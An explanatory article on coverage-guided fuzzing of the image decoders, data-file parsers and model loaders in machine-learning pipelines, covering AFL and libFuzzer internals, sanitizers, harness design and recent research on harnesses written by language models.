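# Coverage-guided fuzzing of machine-learning input parsers and data pipelines

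## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what a machine-learning pipeline parses

Coverage-guided fuzzing is a form of automated software testing. The testing program, called a fuzzer, makes small random changes to sample inputs, runs the target software on each changed copy, and keeps the copies that reach code no earlier input reached. It then makes further changes to those copies, and over millions of runs the inputs reach code that none of the original samples did. The method became popular with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013. Engineers now use it mostly on software that reads files or messages from untrusted sources. OSS-Fuzz, a free service from Google, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

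Before a model can label a photograph, or learn from a million of them, ordinary programs have to fetch each file, unpack it and turn its bytes into numbers. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) describe the data pipeline as a chain of components, each taking the output of the one before. They point out that these components can have faults like any other software, as can the data loader, which assembles the batches for training. The faults they describe mostly produce wrong data, and come from problems such as tangled preparation code or a forgotten experimental branch that runs by accident. Files from untrusted sources add a security risk, because the code that reads them may corrupt its own memory, and whoever supplied the file may then be able to crash the service or take it over.

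### The path of one photograph

Suppose someone uploads a zip archive containing a photograph to a web service that labels pictures. The file passes through six steps, and the uploader's influence shrinks along the way.

| Step | What the stranger controls | Does the code interpret the stranger's bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Network headers, file name, length of the body | Yes |
| Unpack | The archive's directory (names, positions, sizes) and the compressed data | Yes |
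| Decode | Width, height, colour format, decompression tables, metadata, compressed pixels | Yes |
| Resize | Width, height, pixel values | Only through numbers that the decoder passed on |
| Turn into an array | Width, height, number of colour channels | Only through numbers that the decoder passed on |
| Run the model | Pixel values in an array of fixed shape | No |

Most of the risk is in the decoding step, because image formats are complicated. A JPEG file is a sequence of segments, most of which have their own length field, and some contain tables that the decoder needs to decompress the rest. The decoder has to follow those lengths, build those tables and allocate memory based on the image size given in the file. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels may take up 3 megabytes on disk and 36 megabytes once decoded. The resizing code doesn't parse the file format, but it still uses the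 width and height from the header to calculate how much memory to allocate, and a mistake in that calculation is as dangerous as one in the decoder.

By the time the model runs, the array has a shape that the service's programmers chose, often a few hundred pixels on each side. A hostile picture can still fool the model at this point, but that is a different kind of attack. The table assumes that the model itself came from a trusted source. Loading a model file also requires a parser, which is any code that turns a file's bytes into data structures (for media files, it is usually called a decoder). Somebody who downloads a model from a stranger, for example in the GGUF format that llama.cpp reads, therefore lets the stranger control the input to another parser.

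A pipeline may also process images in ways the model doesn't need. GitHub notes that media libraries run in the background for thumbnail generation, file conversion and cloud processing, and that these jobs often write files as well as read them. A service that stores a smaller copy of every upload runs an encoder on untrusted pixels, and researchers have studied encoders much less than decoders.

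Most people write machine-learning programs in Python, where all of this is easy to overlook because one line of code opens a picture. The imaging library Pillow passes a JPEG to libjpeg-turbo, a C library. OpenCV is a C++ library with a Python interface, and the array package NumPy has a core in C. One reason for using these languages is speed. A decoder does many operations on every pixel, and a plain Python loop would need seconds for even one operation on each of those 36 million values. The other reason is that the existing code is hard to replace. The first version of libjpeg dates from 1991, and a replacement would have to handle decades of slightly odd files that the old library already opens. Since almost any language can call a C library, wrapping the old code is less work than rewriting it.

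C does not check whether an array index lies inside the array, and C++ often does not either. Programmers in both languages also have to keep memory allocated for as long as something uses it. A wrong length in a file usually ends in an error message in Python, but in C it may make the program read or overwrite memory next to the buffer.

### The fuzzing loop

Before fuzzing starts, the tester writes a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test, and collects seeds, the sample files the fuzzer starts from. The compiler adds instrumentation, extra code that records which parts of the program each input runs. The corpus consists of the seeds plus any mutants (modified inputs) that the fuzzer keeps.

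The steps below follow AFL++'s *Technical Details*. Zalewski wrote that document for the original AFL, and the maintainers of AFL++, its successor, now label it outdated, but the basic loop is still the same.

1. Pick an entry from the corpus. AFL prefers a subset of small, fast files that together still cover everything seen so far, usually a fifth to a tenth of the whole. While some of these favourites are still waiting for their first turn, it skips the other entries 99% of the time.
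2. Mutate it. AFL begins with systematic changes: it flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer. After that it stacks random changes on top of each other and splices files together.
3. Run the program on the mutant. Starting a program takes time, so AFL starts it once, halts it before it reads any input, and clones the halted process for each run. It gives up on a run that takes about five times as long as normal.
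4. Compare the coverage of this run with the record of all earlier runs.
5. Keep the mutant if it did something new, and otherwise discard it. If the program crashed, save the input separately for a person to look at.

These steps don't require a description of the file format. The fuzzer mutates inputs blindly, and its only guidance comes from choosing which ones to keep. The manual for *libFuzzer*, which is part of the LLVM compiler project, gives a small example. Its test function crashes only if the input begins with the three characters "HI!", which it checks one at a time. A random three-byte string has one chance in about 16.8 million of matching. In the manual's sample session, libFuzzer started without any seed inputs, its coverage rose at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash came soon after run 1,832. Each correct character opened a new branch, so the fuzzer could keep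 the partly correct input and build on it.

Coverage guidance depends on partial successes. If a parser compares four bytes in a single operation, three correct bytes produce the same coverage as none, and the chance of a random match falls to one in 4.3 billion. libFuzzer therefore also intercepts the program's comparison instructions by default and uses the values it finds there to guide its mutations. That probably helped in the "HI!" run too, so the example slightly overstates how well coverage works on its own.

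### The coverage map on a toy parser

To measure coverage, a fuzzer treats the program as a set of basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish. A jump from one block to another is an edge, and edge coverage records which edges the program has taken. Here is a parser for an invented image format that consists of the letter P, one byte for the number of pixels, and then the pixels. The comments mark the blocks.

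```c
int parse(const uint8_t *in, size_t size) {
    int sum = 0; size_t i = 0;      // A
    if (size < 2)                   // A
        return -1;                  // B
    if (in[0] != 'P')               // C
        return -1;                  // D
    while (i < in[1])               // E
        sum += in[2 + i++];         // F
    return sum;                     // G
}
```

This example uses three inputs of three bytes each. The first is a poor seed because it starts with the wrong letter, X. The second differs from the first by one bit, which changes the X to P. The third differs from the second by one bit, which changes the pixel count from 1 to 3.

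| Input | Edges taken, with counts | What it adds to the map |
|---|---|---|
| X, 1, 7 | A→C 1, C→D 1 | Both edges |
| P, 1, 7 | A→C 1, C→E 1, E→F 1, F→E 1, E→G 1 | Four edges: C→E, E→F, F→E, E→G |
| P, 3, 7 | A→C 1, C→E 1, E→F 3, F→E 3, E→G 1 | No edge, but a new count for E→F and F→E |

The third input stays in the corpus because AFL also counts how often each edge ran. It sorts the counts into eight buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more) and keeps any input that moves an edge's count into a bucket new for that edge. A loop that runs three times instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, but one that runs 41 times instead of 40 does not. If AFL treated every count as different, the corpus would fill up with files that differ only in length.

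The map itself is an array of 65,536 bytes. At compile time every block gets a random number, and each time the program enters a block, the instrumentation does something equivalent to this:

```c
index = current ^ previous;     // combine the two block numbers
map[index] += 1;
previous = current >> 1;        // shift right by one bit
```

The caret stands for exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The shift in the last line distinguishes a jump from its reverse. If block E has the number 12 and block F the number 10, the jump from E to F combines 10 with 6, half of 12, and lands on byte 12 of the map. The jump back combines 12 with 5 and lands on byte 9. Without the shift, both jumps would land on byte 6, and the fuzzer could not tell them apart.

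Two unrelated edges can land on the same byte by chance. According to AFL++, 3.5% of edges collide in a program with 5,000 branches, about the size of the image library libpng, and 30% in one with 50,000. If a new edge shares its byte with an old one, the fuzzer may discard the input that found it, according to a note on map density in the AFL++ source that Debian distributes. A larger map has fewer collisions but takes longer to compare after every run. Current versions no longer use a fixed map size, and the limit has been four billion edges since version 4.20c, according to AFL++'s *Releases* page.

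Zalewski tested how much feedback helps on GNU patch, a program that applies text changes to files, with a dummy text file as the only seed. Blind fuzzing of comparable length reached 228 blocks. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised the total to 855, tracking edges instead of blocks raised it to 1,452, and tracking both edges and hit counts raised it to 1,765. He repeated the test with a valid patch file as the seed and only the simple systematic mutations. Blind fuzzing then reached 1,101 blocks and the full method 1,452. These are single sessions on one program, so the exact ratios mean little. But the full method reached nearly eight times as many blocks as blind fuzzing in the first test and only about a third more in the second, which suggests that a good seed provides much of the coverage that would otherwise depend on feedback.

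An edge map records individual jumps but not the order in which they occur. AFL therefore discards an input that takes previously seen edges in a new order if their hit counts also fall in previously seen buckets. This keeps the corpus manageable, but it prevents the fuzzer from distinguishing some program states.

The same loop can run on a very different notion of coverage. TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow published in 2018, mutates the inputs of a neural network and looks at the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. An input counts as new if its activations lie far enough from those of every input kept so far. Edges would be of little use there, since a network runs nearly the same code whatever picture it gets. The search is for misbehaviour of the model, such as a calculation that ends in "not a number", or a disagreement between a network and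 a copy of it that uses less precise arithmetic. TensorFuzz works on arrays that are already valid inputs, so it has nothing to tell about memory bugs in the decoder that produced them. (Steered fuzzing, which turns a wrong result such as a missed face into a deliberate crash, leaves the search to an ordinary fuzzer.)

### Memory errors and the sanitizers that catch them

Most of the errors that fuzzers find in parsers are of a few kinds. A heap buffer overflow is a read or write past the end of a block of dynamically allocated memory. Overflowing writes are more dangerous because they can change neighbouring data that the program later uses. An out-of-bounds read is any read outside the limits of a buffer, on the heap or elsewhere. It may crash the program or copy data from outside the buffer into the output. In a use-after-free, the program releases a block of memory and later uses it through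 an old pointer, when the block may hold something else. A double free releases the same block twice, which can corrupt the memory allocator's records.

An integer overflow occurs when an arithmetic result is too large for its type. It is not itself a memory error but often leads to one. If a decoder multiplies a width of 65,536 by a height of 65,536 in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, the result is 0. A program that uses that result to size a buffer allocates almost no memory, then writes the whole picture into it. The C standard guarantees this wrapping for unsigned types such as `unsigned int`. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so the program may do anything.

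A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. The simplest rule is to look for a crash, but this is a poor way to detect memory errors. The third input to the toy parser has a pixel count of 3 but only one pixel, so the loop reads two bytes past the end of the input. Memory allocators usually round small requests up, so those two bytes exist, and the function returns a meaningless sum instead of crashing. The fuzzer saves the input to its corpus because it triggered new behaviour, but doesn't report the bug.

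A sanitizer is a compiler feature that stops the program when such an error occurs. AddressSanitizer adds a check before memory reads and writes. It also surrounds each allocated block with forbidden zones and delays the reuse of freed blocks, so that a stray access hits memory the program must not touch. If the harness puts the toy input in a heap block of exactly three bytes, the first read past the end stops the program and produces a report showing the faulty line and where the program allocated the block. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* page, the tool catches out-of-bounds accesses to the heap, stack and global variables, as well as use-after-free and double free.

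AddressSanitizer typically makes a program run half as fast. It also uses more memory, especially in programs that make many small allocations, and up to three times as much stack. The LLVM project advises against using it in production because its runtime library could weaken the program's security. It stops at the first error by design, because a program's behavior after memory corruption is unreliable evidence. False alarms are rare, but its check on containers such as C++ vectors can raise them when the tester has compiled only part of the program with AddressSanitizer. This can easily happen with a Python package that bundles several prebuilt C++ libraries.

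UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects arithmetic and type errors, including signed integer overflow, shifts by too many bits, use of null pointers, and conversions of floating-point numbers that do not fit the target type. It slows the program only slightly. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* page documents two defaults that matter for parsers. First, the standard group of checks leaves out unsigned integer overflow, because wrapping is legal there and some programs do it on purpose. The 65,536 by 65,536 picture would therefore pass without a report unless the tester turns that check on separately. Second, most checks print a message and let the program continue, so the tester has to set them to end the program if the fuzzer detects only crashes.

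Advice differs on when to turn on the sanitizers. LLVM advises combining libFuzzer with one or both in most cases. The GitHub article describes first trying to get above 90% code coverage with them off, which makes runs faster. That order is reasonable only if the whole corpus later goes through a build with sanitizers. Otherwise, inputs like the toy parser's third one stay in the corpus unnoticed.

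Fuzzers also apply their own rules to runs that don't trigger a memory error. By default, libFuzzer treats an input as a failure if it needs more than two gigabytes of memory or 1,200 seconds. For a service that decodes images from untrusted users, the memory limit is useful but the time limit is far too long. The tester can lower both.

### The fuzzers in use in 2026

AFL++ is the community's continuation of AFL. Google's copy of AFL has been archived since its last change in July 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Independent security researchers, including Marc Heuse and Dominik Maier, maintain AFL++. Its newest version in December 2025 was 4.35c, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *american-fuzzy-lop-4.35c is available* (2025).

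libFuzzer comes with Clang and is the easiest to start with, but it is in maintenance only. Its original authors have stopped developing it, and LLVM promises fixes for important bugs and little else. They moved to a new engine, Centipede, which Google has since merged into FuzzTest. Google's *FuzzTest* page presents FuzzTest as the successor to libFuzzer and reports that it has replaced the older style of harness inside the company. With it, a programmer writes a fuzz test next to the ordinary unit tests and states a property that should hold for a whole range of inputs. It works only for C++. Development is brisk: in July 2026 the newest changes in the Google repository were hours old.

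Honggfuzz, also from Google, runs on all processor cores from a single process. It is a small project, but Open Hub, which tracks open-source development, counted 53 changes by four contributors in the year to March 2026, up from 16 changes the year before.

LibAFL, from the AFL++ group, is a Rust library for building custom fuzzers, such as one that mutates a syntax tree instead of raw bytes. Its QEMU components, which fuzz programs without their source code, reached version 0.15.3 around May 2025, according to package data from Ecosyste.ms.

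For most parsers, developers can switch between AFL and libFuzzer later. A libFuzzer harness is a single function that takes an array of bytes and its length. The function does not depend on libFuzzer, and LLVM recommends running it under other fuzzers as well. Developers can also alternate AFL and libFuzzer on one corpus directory, so that each starts from the inputs the other found.

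## Choosing the code to fuzz and writing the harness

A machine-learning pipeline usually contains more third-party code than its developers have time to fuzz, so they have to decide what to test first. The choice depends mostly on which parts handle untrusted data.

### Where outside data enters

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) studied Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, then-popular frameworks for building neural networks. They described three attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can supply data: the inputs of a finished application, the training data, and model files made by others. Parser flaws can help an attacker at all three. For example, they noticed that the frameworks parsed some images differently from ordinary image viewers. An attacker could exploit such a difference to get a harmful image past the people checking a training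 set.

The researchers also counted dependencies. Caffe 1.0 loaded 137 libraries, TensorFlow 1.2.1 imported 97 Python modules, and Torch7 used 48 Lua modules. These counts are not comparable, because one Python module can load several C libraries. All 15 CVEs they listed were in dependencies: eleven in OpenCV, and one each in NumPy, the audio module wave.py, and the image libraries JasPer and OpenEXR. The list partly reflects their method, because they relied heavily on fuzzing, which works better on parsers than on models.

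Caffe and Torch7 have since fallen out of use, but current stacks also depend on many libraries. Pillow's prebuilt packages include libjpeg-turbo, libtiff, libwebp, OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000, FreeType for fonts and Little CMS for colour profiles. Running `python3 -m PIL` lists the libraries that a Pillow installation uses, and OpenCV's `getBuildInformation()` does the same. Both are worth running because the prebuilt OpenCV package has its own copies of several of these decoders. A service that imports both packages may have two versions of libjpeg-turbo, and fuzzing one does not test the other.

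*Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) divides a machine-learning program into components and describes what a bug in each could do. The table below is a shorter version of the paper's table.

| Component | What can go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Too few checks on the input | Corrupted training, wrong labels or clusters, denial of service, code execution |
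| Prediction | Numeric overflow or underflow, "not a number" values, lost precision | Corrupted training, wrong labels |
| Cost function and minimisation (the training loop) | The same numeric errors | Corrupted training, denial of service |
| Model representation | Lost precision when the program stores the model | Corrupted training, wrong labels |
| Clustering | The same numeric errors as in prediction | Wrong clusters |

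Feature extraction, which includes parsing, turns raw input into numbers. Stevens and colleagues argue that every outside attack must go through it because no other component communicates with the outside. It is also the only stage in the table with code execution. Stevens and colleagues assume the model is trusted, whereas Xiao and colleagues also count downloaded model files as an attack surface.

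*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, examines the code changes that fixed 683 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, NumPy, pandas and three other libraries up to September 2021. Integer overflows accounted for 145 and buffer errors for 96. The largest category, memory (33%), includes memory leaks and infinite loops, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The study does not separate code that parses files from code that does arithmetic on arrays already in memory, so it offers little help in choosing a parser. However, the number of integer overflows is a good reason to turn on the sanitizer checks for them.

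### Ranking the targets

These findings suggest four questions to ask about each piece of code:

1. Who controls the bytes it reads?
2. Can it corrupt memory? C and C++ code usually can. Parsers in safer languages still have bugs, but these tend to be less serious. FuzzingBrain, a research group at Texas A&M University, found a decompression bomb in the Java version of the data format Apache Avro, for example. This is a small file that expands until memory runs out.
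3. What could an attacker do from inside the process? A decoder that shares a process with the database password is more dangerous than one in a process that can only return pixels.
4. How thoroughly have other people already fuzzed it?

The first question filters out code whose input bytes no outsider can influence, because the other answers hardly matter for that code. The remaining questions determine the order in which to fuzz the rest.

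Suppose a company runs a service that captions photographs. Users upload JPEG, WebP, or raw files from one brand of camera, and the service also saves a thumbnail of each picture. The company wrote its own decoder for the raw files and trained its own model. Everything runs in one process.

| Code | Who controls the bytes | Language | Existing fuzzing | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's raw-file decoder | Uploader | C++ | None | 1 |
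| Thumbnail encoder | Uploader, through the pixels and image size | C | Some | 2 |
| JPEG and WebP decoders | Uploader | C | A lot | 3 |
| Code that tidies up the caption | Uploader, indirectly through the model | Python | None | 4 |
| Model loader | The company | C++ | Varies | 5 |

The third question does not affect the order here because all the code has the same privileges. It would if the company moved the raw-file decoder into a restricted process. The order of the second and third rows is debatable because the decoders read the uploader's bytes more directly, but the encoder has probably had less testing. If the company later lets customers bring their own models, the loader moves to the top of the list.

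The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because a project can have fuzz targets (another name for harnesses) that miss the important code. *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in TensorFlow. OSS-Fuzz was running simple targets, such as those for Base64 encoding and file path handling, but compilation problems kept out TensorFlow's targets for its image and audio decoders. When the researchers built these targets, they found an error in the WAV decoder. PyTorch had no fuzz targets at the time, so they wrote some for loading saved models and for other parsing code. Brown University's *IvySyn* (2023) reports 61 new vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, 39 of them with CVEs, even though Google was continuously testing TensorFlow.

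Other projects have broader coverage. Pillow has kept Python harnesses for images and fonts among its tests since 2021. The Chromium source repository lists separate libwebp targets for decoding, encoding, animation, and splitting or assembling WebP files. Still, in April 2026 FuzzingBrain reported a null-pointer crash in a libwebp function that assembles files, and the maintainers fixed it within two days. A service that only decodes WebP would never call that function. Before assuming a library is well tested, a developer should check whether its fuzz targets reach the functions the service uses. The public Fuzz Introspector website shows this for projects in OSS-Fuzz.

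Large libraries need a ranking of their own, since they may have hundreds of public functions. FuzzingBrain groups the functions by task, such as "parse a PNG image", and gives each group a danger score:

danger = sum over the group's core functions of (unsafe operations in the function ÷ its depth)

Unsafe operations are calls such as `memcpy`, `malloc` and `free`. Depth is the number of calls between the public entry point and the function. A function with four unsafe operations at depth 1 adds 4 to the score, and one with six at depth 3 adds 2. The formula favours code that outside data reaches in few calls. It may underrate decoders that write pixels in a plain loop, because a loop can overrun its buffer without making any of these calls.

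Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*. Of 40 real bugs in 23 projects, 70% came from their project's two highest-ranked groups. The researchers then fuzzed the groups ranked sixth to tenth in five projects where the top five had produced bugs, and the 25 harnesses found no new memory errors. Five projects are a small sample, but the result supports starting with a few good targets instead of covering everything.

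### Writing the harness

The harness below tests OpenCV's image decoders through `imdecode`, the function programs call to decode an image already in memory.

```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 16 || size > 200000)        // too short or too slow
        return 0;
    std::vector<uint8_t> file(data, data + size);
    try {
        cv::Mat image = cv::imdecode(file, cv::IMREAD_COLOR);
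    } catch (const cv::Exception &) {
        // OpenCV rejected a bad file, as it should
    }
    return 0;
}
```

It is short, but most of the design decisions matter.

The harness calls a public function, so any file that crashes it would probably crash a real program too. Harnesses that call internal functions often produce crashes that no file can cause. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library that decodes raw camera files. One of its internal functions expects a pointer to a complete image structure, which LibRaw normally builds itself. An automatically written harness passed it a block of random bytes instead. The function crashed as soon as it treated those bytes as pointers, but the crash was not evidence of how LibRaw handles damaged photographs. Calling internal functions does reach deep code faster, so FuzzingBrain allows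 it if the tester can reproduce the crash through the public interface.

The fuzzer passes each input directly to the decoder from memory, because writing it to disk and reading it back would slow down every run. If a library can only open files by name, the tester can use an in-memory file system.

**The harness should keep no state between runs.** libFuzzer calls this function millions of times in the same process. If the harness leaves a cache or a changed setting behind, a crash may depend on an earlier input, in which case the saved file will not reproduce it. Leaks make memory use grow until the fuzzer reports a memory error on an input that didn't cause it. Here, C++ releases the image and the copy of the file automatically at the end of each run. In C, the harness has to release them itself, including when the decoder returns an error.

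**Size and time limits.** The limit of 200,000 bytes applies to the file, but a small file can declare a very large image. The harness should use the same pixel limit as the service, which for OpenCV is set with the environment variable `OPENCV_IO_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`. With a looser limit, the fuzzer will report memory exhaustion on files the service would reject, and with a tighter one it may miss integer overflows, many of which occur only with large dimensions. A time limit of a few seconds per run catches files that would tie up the service.

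**Instrumentation everywhere.** OpenCV passes JPEG data to a JPEG library and PNG data to a PNG library. If the tester compiles only OpenCV with instrumentation, the fuzzer receives no coverage from those libraries and cannot tell which mutants got further into the format. AddressSanitizer also becomes much weaker. It still checks calls such as `memcpy`, but it misses ordinary reads and writes in code that the compiler did not instrument. The tester therefore has to build every library on the path from source with the same options, a step that some long-fuzzed projects have skipped. (Checksums and compression also obstruct the fuzzer, but they are easier to deal with when building the seed corpus.)

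A harness should also try the options that the service uses. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (July 2026) described a campaign against the compression library zlib, which OSS-Fuzz already covers. Several of the campaign's builds used unusual compile-time settings, because the default build leaves some code out. The most productive harness tested states of zlib's file functions that random bytes alone would not have produced, because they arise only when the operating system cannot accept data as fast as the program writes it.

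### Why the harness leaves out the model

The harness stops after decoding, before the picture reaches the model, mainly for speed. For illustration, if decoding takes 0.5 milliseconds and decoding plus running the model takes 50 milliseconds, including the model makes each test take 100 times as long. A ratio like this is plausible for small test images.

| Harness | Time per run | Runs per second | Runs per day |
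|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and model | 50 ms | 20 | 1.7 million |
| Decoder only | 0.5 ms | 2,000 | 173 million |

The full pipeline would need 100 days to do as many runs as the decoder harness does in one day. With AddressSanitizer on, the decoder harness would still do about 86 million runs a day.

Size limits matter for the same reason. If 1% of inputs take 50 milliseconds because they declare large pictures, the average run takes 0.995 milliseconds instead of 0.5, and throughput falls by about half. SRLabs, a security consultancy, also advises disabling expensive operations in fuzzing builds and using stubs in place of outside services that are not being tested. For an image service, these might include writing logs or fetching a colour profile over the network.

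Leaving the model out of the harness reduces coverage only slightly, because the model runs nearly the same code for every image. Xiao and colleagues saw this in a classifier for handwritten digits.

A harness that runs only the decoder misses bugs in the steps between decoder and model, such as a resizing routine that fails on an image one pixel wide. To find these bugs, the tester can write a slower harness for the whole pipeline and run it on the finished corpus from fuzzing the decoder. At 50 milliseconds each, 10,000 files take a little over eight minutes.

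### Harnesses that test nothing

A harness can compile, run for years and still miss its target. FuzzingBrain checked 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects against a 16-point checklist. Half the points concern the harness's own code, such as whether the fuzzer's bytes reach the function under test and whether any state survives between runs. The other half concern correct use of the library, such as initialising objects in the right order and checking return values. The audit found 53 faults, and by the end of April 2026 maintainers had confirmed 45 of them and merged fixes for 35.

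One fault was in a harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes YAML files. The harness was supposed to parse a file, write it out again, and compare the two versions. One of its helper functions returned 1 for success, but the harness treated 1 as failure and quit after the first successful step, so the writing code never ran. Negating the check with an exclamation mark raised coverage from 166 edges to 2,479.

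OpenCV's harness for FileStorage, which reads and writes the library's own data files, also consisted almost entirely of dead code, and repairing it increased edge coverage by 986%. Sheng and colleagues measured these gains in 60-second runs without seeds, so they can't be used to predict the gain from a long campaign, but they show that the old harnesses barely touched the code they were supposed to test.

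Repairing a harness can also expose old bugs. An OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order and never reached the encryption code. Within seconds of the repair, the fuzzer found an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's implementation of the DES cipher for more than 25 years.

The simplest way to catch such mistakes is to look at a coverage report after the first few minutes of fuzzing. If a valid JPEG does not reach the code that decompresses pixels, the harness is wrong. FuzzingBrain automates a similar check by setting a breakpoint on the target function in a debugger and confirming that an input reaches it.

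### Fuzzing from Python

Most machine-learning developers would rather write the harness in Python. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, lets them do so. It uses libFuzzer underneath and adds its own instrumentation to Python bytecode, the compiled form of Python that the interpreter runs. The developer can instrument imported libraries, selected functions, or everything loaded in the interpreter. An uncaught exception counts as a failure, as does a sanitizer report. A harness for Pillow might look like this:

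```python
import atheris, io, sys
with atheris.instrument_imports():
    from PIL import Image

def test_one_input(data):
    try:
        Image.open(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
    except (OSError, Image.DecompressionBombError):
        pass        # errors that the service already handles

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one_input)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

The harness calls `load()` because `Image.open` reads only enough of the file to identify it, and Pillow doesn't decode the pixels until the program needs them. Without `load()`, the harness would mostly test header parsing.

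With the ordinary Pillow package, this harness would still be a poor test of the decoders. Atheris instruments Python bytecode, but the package's copy of libjpeg-turbo is machine code compiled without coverage counters or sanitizers. The fuzzer can't distinguish two JPEG files that take very different paths through the decoder if the same Python code runs for both. A small overflow in the decoder may also go undetected. The developer therefore has to rebuild both Pillow's C extension and the C libraries it uses. Yegorov and colleagues used the compiler option `-fsanitize=fuzzer-no-link,address`, which adds coverage counters and AddressSanitizer but leaves out libFuzzer's main program, because Python already has one.

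Researchers at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow tested this approach by adding Atheris to Sydr-Fuzz, their toolset for fuzzing and crash analysis. They chose Python functions that lead to parsers in C or C++. They ran each target on up to four processor cores and stopped after 24 hours, or earlier if coverage had not grown for an hour.

| Library | What they fuzzed | Crashing inputs | Distinct bugs |
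|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.13 | `torch.jit.load`, which loads a saved model | 345 | 2 |
| h5py 3.8.0 | `h5py.File`, which opens an HDF5 data file | 190 | 1 |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | Functions in the io, audio, image, keras and strings modules | 0 | 0 |

All three bugs were in C or C++ code below the Python layer. The two PyTorch bugs, a null-pointer error and an invalid read, were in FlatBuffers, a third-party library for storing structured data. The h5py bug was an out-of-bounds read in the HDF5 library. Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, used h5py to save and load models, so the bug also affected a model-file parser. The researchers submitted fixes for all three.

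Fuzzing the C and C++ interfaces directly could also trigger the same bugs, so finding them did not require Python. A Python harness takes a few lines and tests the Python and native layers at once, but it is slow. Atheris takes a long time to start, and rerunning the 345 PyTorch crashes to produce reports took over an hour, or about 11 seconds each. For a C library with a simple interface, a C++ harness is usually the better choice. Python makes more sense when the extension is hard to call directly or when the Python code does some of the parsing itself.

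### Harnesses written by language models

FuzzingBrain estimates that a harness takes one to two days to write by hand. In 2023, Google started using language models to write harnesses, in a system called OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how the model, like a developer, drafts a harness, fixes compilation errors, runs the harness briefly to catch obvious mistakes, then fuzzes for longer and examines the crashes. By November 2024 the system had increased coverage in 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities. One was in a cJSON library function that already had a human-written harness, so a second harness for the same code can be worthwhile.

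The main problem is false alarms, meaning crashes caused by the harness rather than the library. Amusuo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,555 functions in mid-2025. The system classified about 70% of the crashes as false alarms. OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets functions with low coverage, which are often deep inside a library, where callers have already checked the data. Each harness cost less than a dollar, so the time people spend on false alarms could easily cost more than the harnesses.

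As a first remedy, the researchers had another agent work out the rules for calling each function before the system wrote the harness. The share of harnesses that obeyed all the rules rose from 39% to 63%, but the number of crashes fell by only 2–8%. Many crashes came from other functions that the harness also called. The second remedy was an agent that checked whether a real program could trigger each crash. It rejected 57–65% of the crashes that had passed the earlier screening. However, the researchers judged only 10 of 20 sampled analyses reliable, and the agent reached the same verdict in three repeated runs only 68% of the time. A team that discards everything this agent rejects will probably lose some real bugs.

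Sheng and colleagues instead check the harness before fuzzing begins. Their system, QuartetFuzz, studies how the library is meant to be used, writes the harness, and then creates inputs designed to expose mistakes in the harness. They compared it with OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz, another harness generator, on 100 tasks for which good human-written harnesses existed. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had five attempts to produce a harness that compiled. QuartetFuzz matched the coverage of the human-written harnesses. Without the self-testing step, its success rate fell from 96% to 84%, because 12 harnesses compiled and ran but never reached their target.

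| System | Working harnesses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in Amusuo and colleagues | – | About 70% of crashes |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in Sheng and colleagues | 64 of 100 | – |
| PromeFuzz, in Sheng and colleagues | 74 of 100 | – |
| QuartetFuzz, in Sheng and colleagues | 96 of 100 | 44 of 81 crashes before reporting, 2 of 42 bug reports |

When Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz on 23 projects, 44 of the initial crashes, more than half, still came from faulty harnesses. The system caught these crashes and repaired the harnesses before maintainers saw them, so they don't count towards the 4.8% false-alarm rate that the researchers give for their 42 reports. Eleven of those reports were still waiting for an answer. Among the 31 that maintainers had answered, the rate was 6.5%.

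The group also generated 472 harnesses for Chromium and the libraries it depends on, including libwebp and libpng, in about two weeks. It dropped 52 findings after its own checks and reported 30. Maintainers had accepted 16 and rejected 3 by the end of April 2026. One rejected report described a real memory error in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, that occurs when V8 loads a malicious snapshot file. V8's security policy assumes snapshots come from a trusted source. Maintainers could reject reports about model files for the same reason, so it helps to read a project's security policy before fuzzing its model loader.

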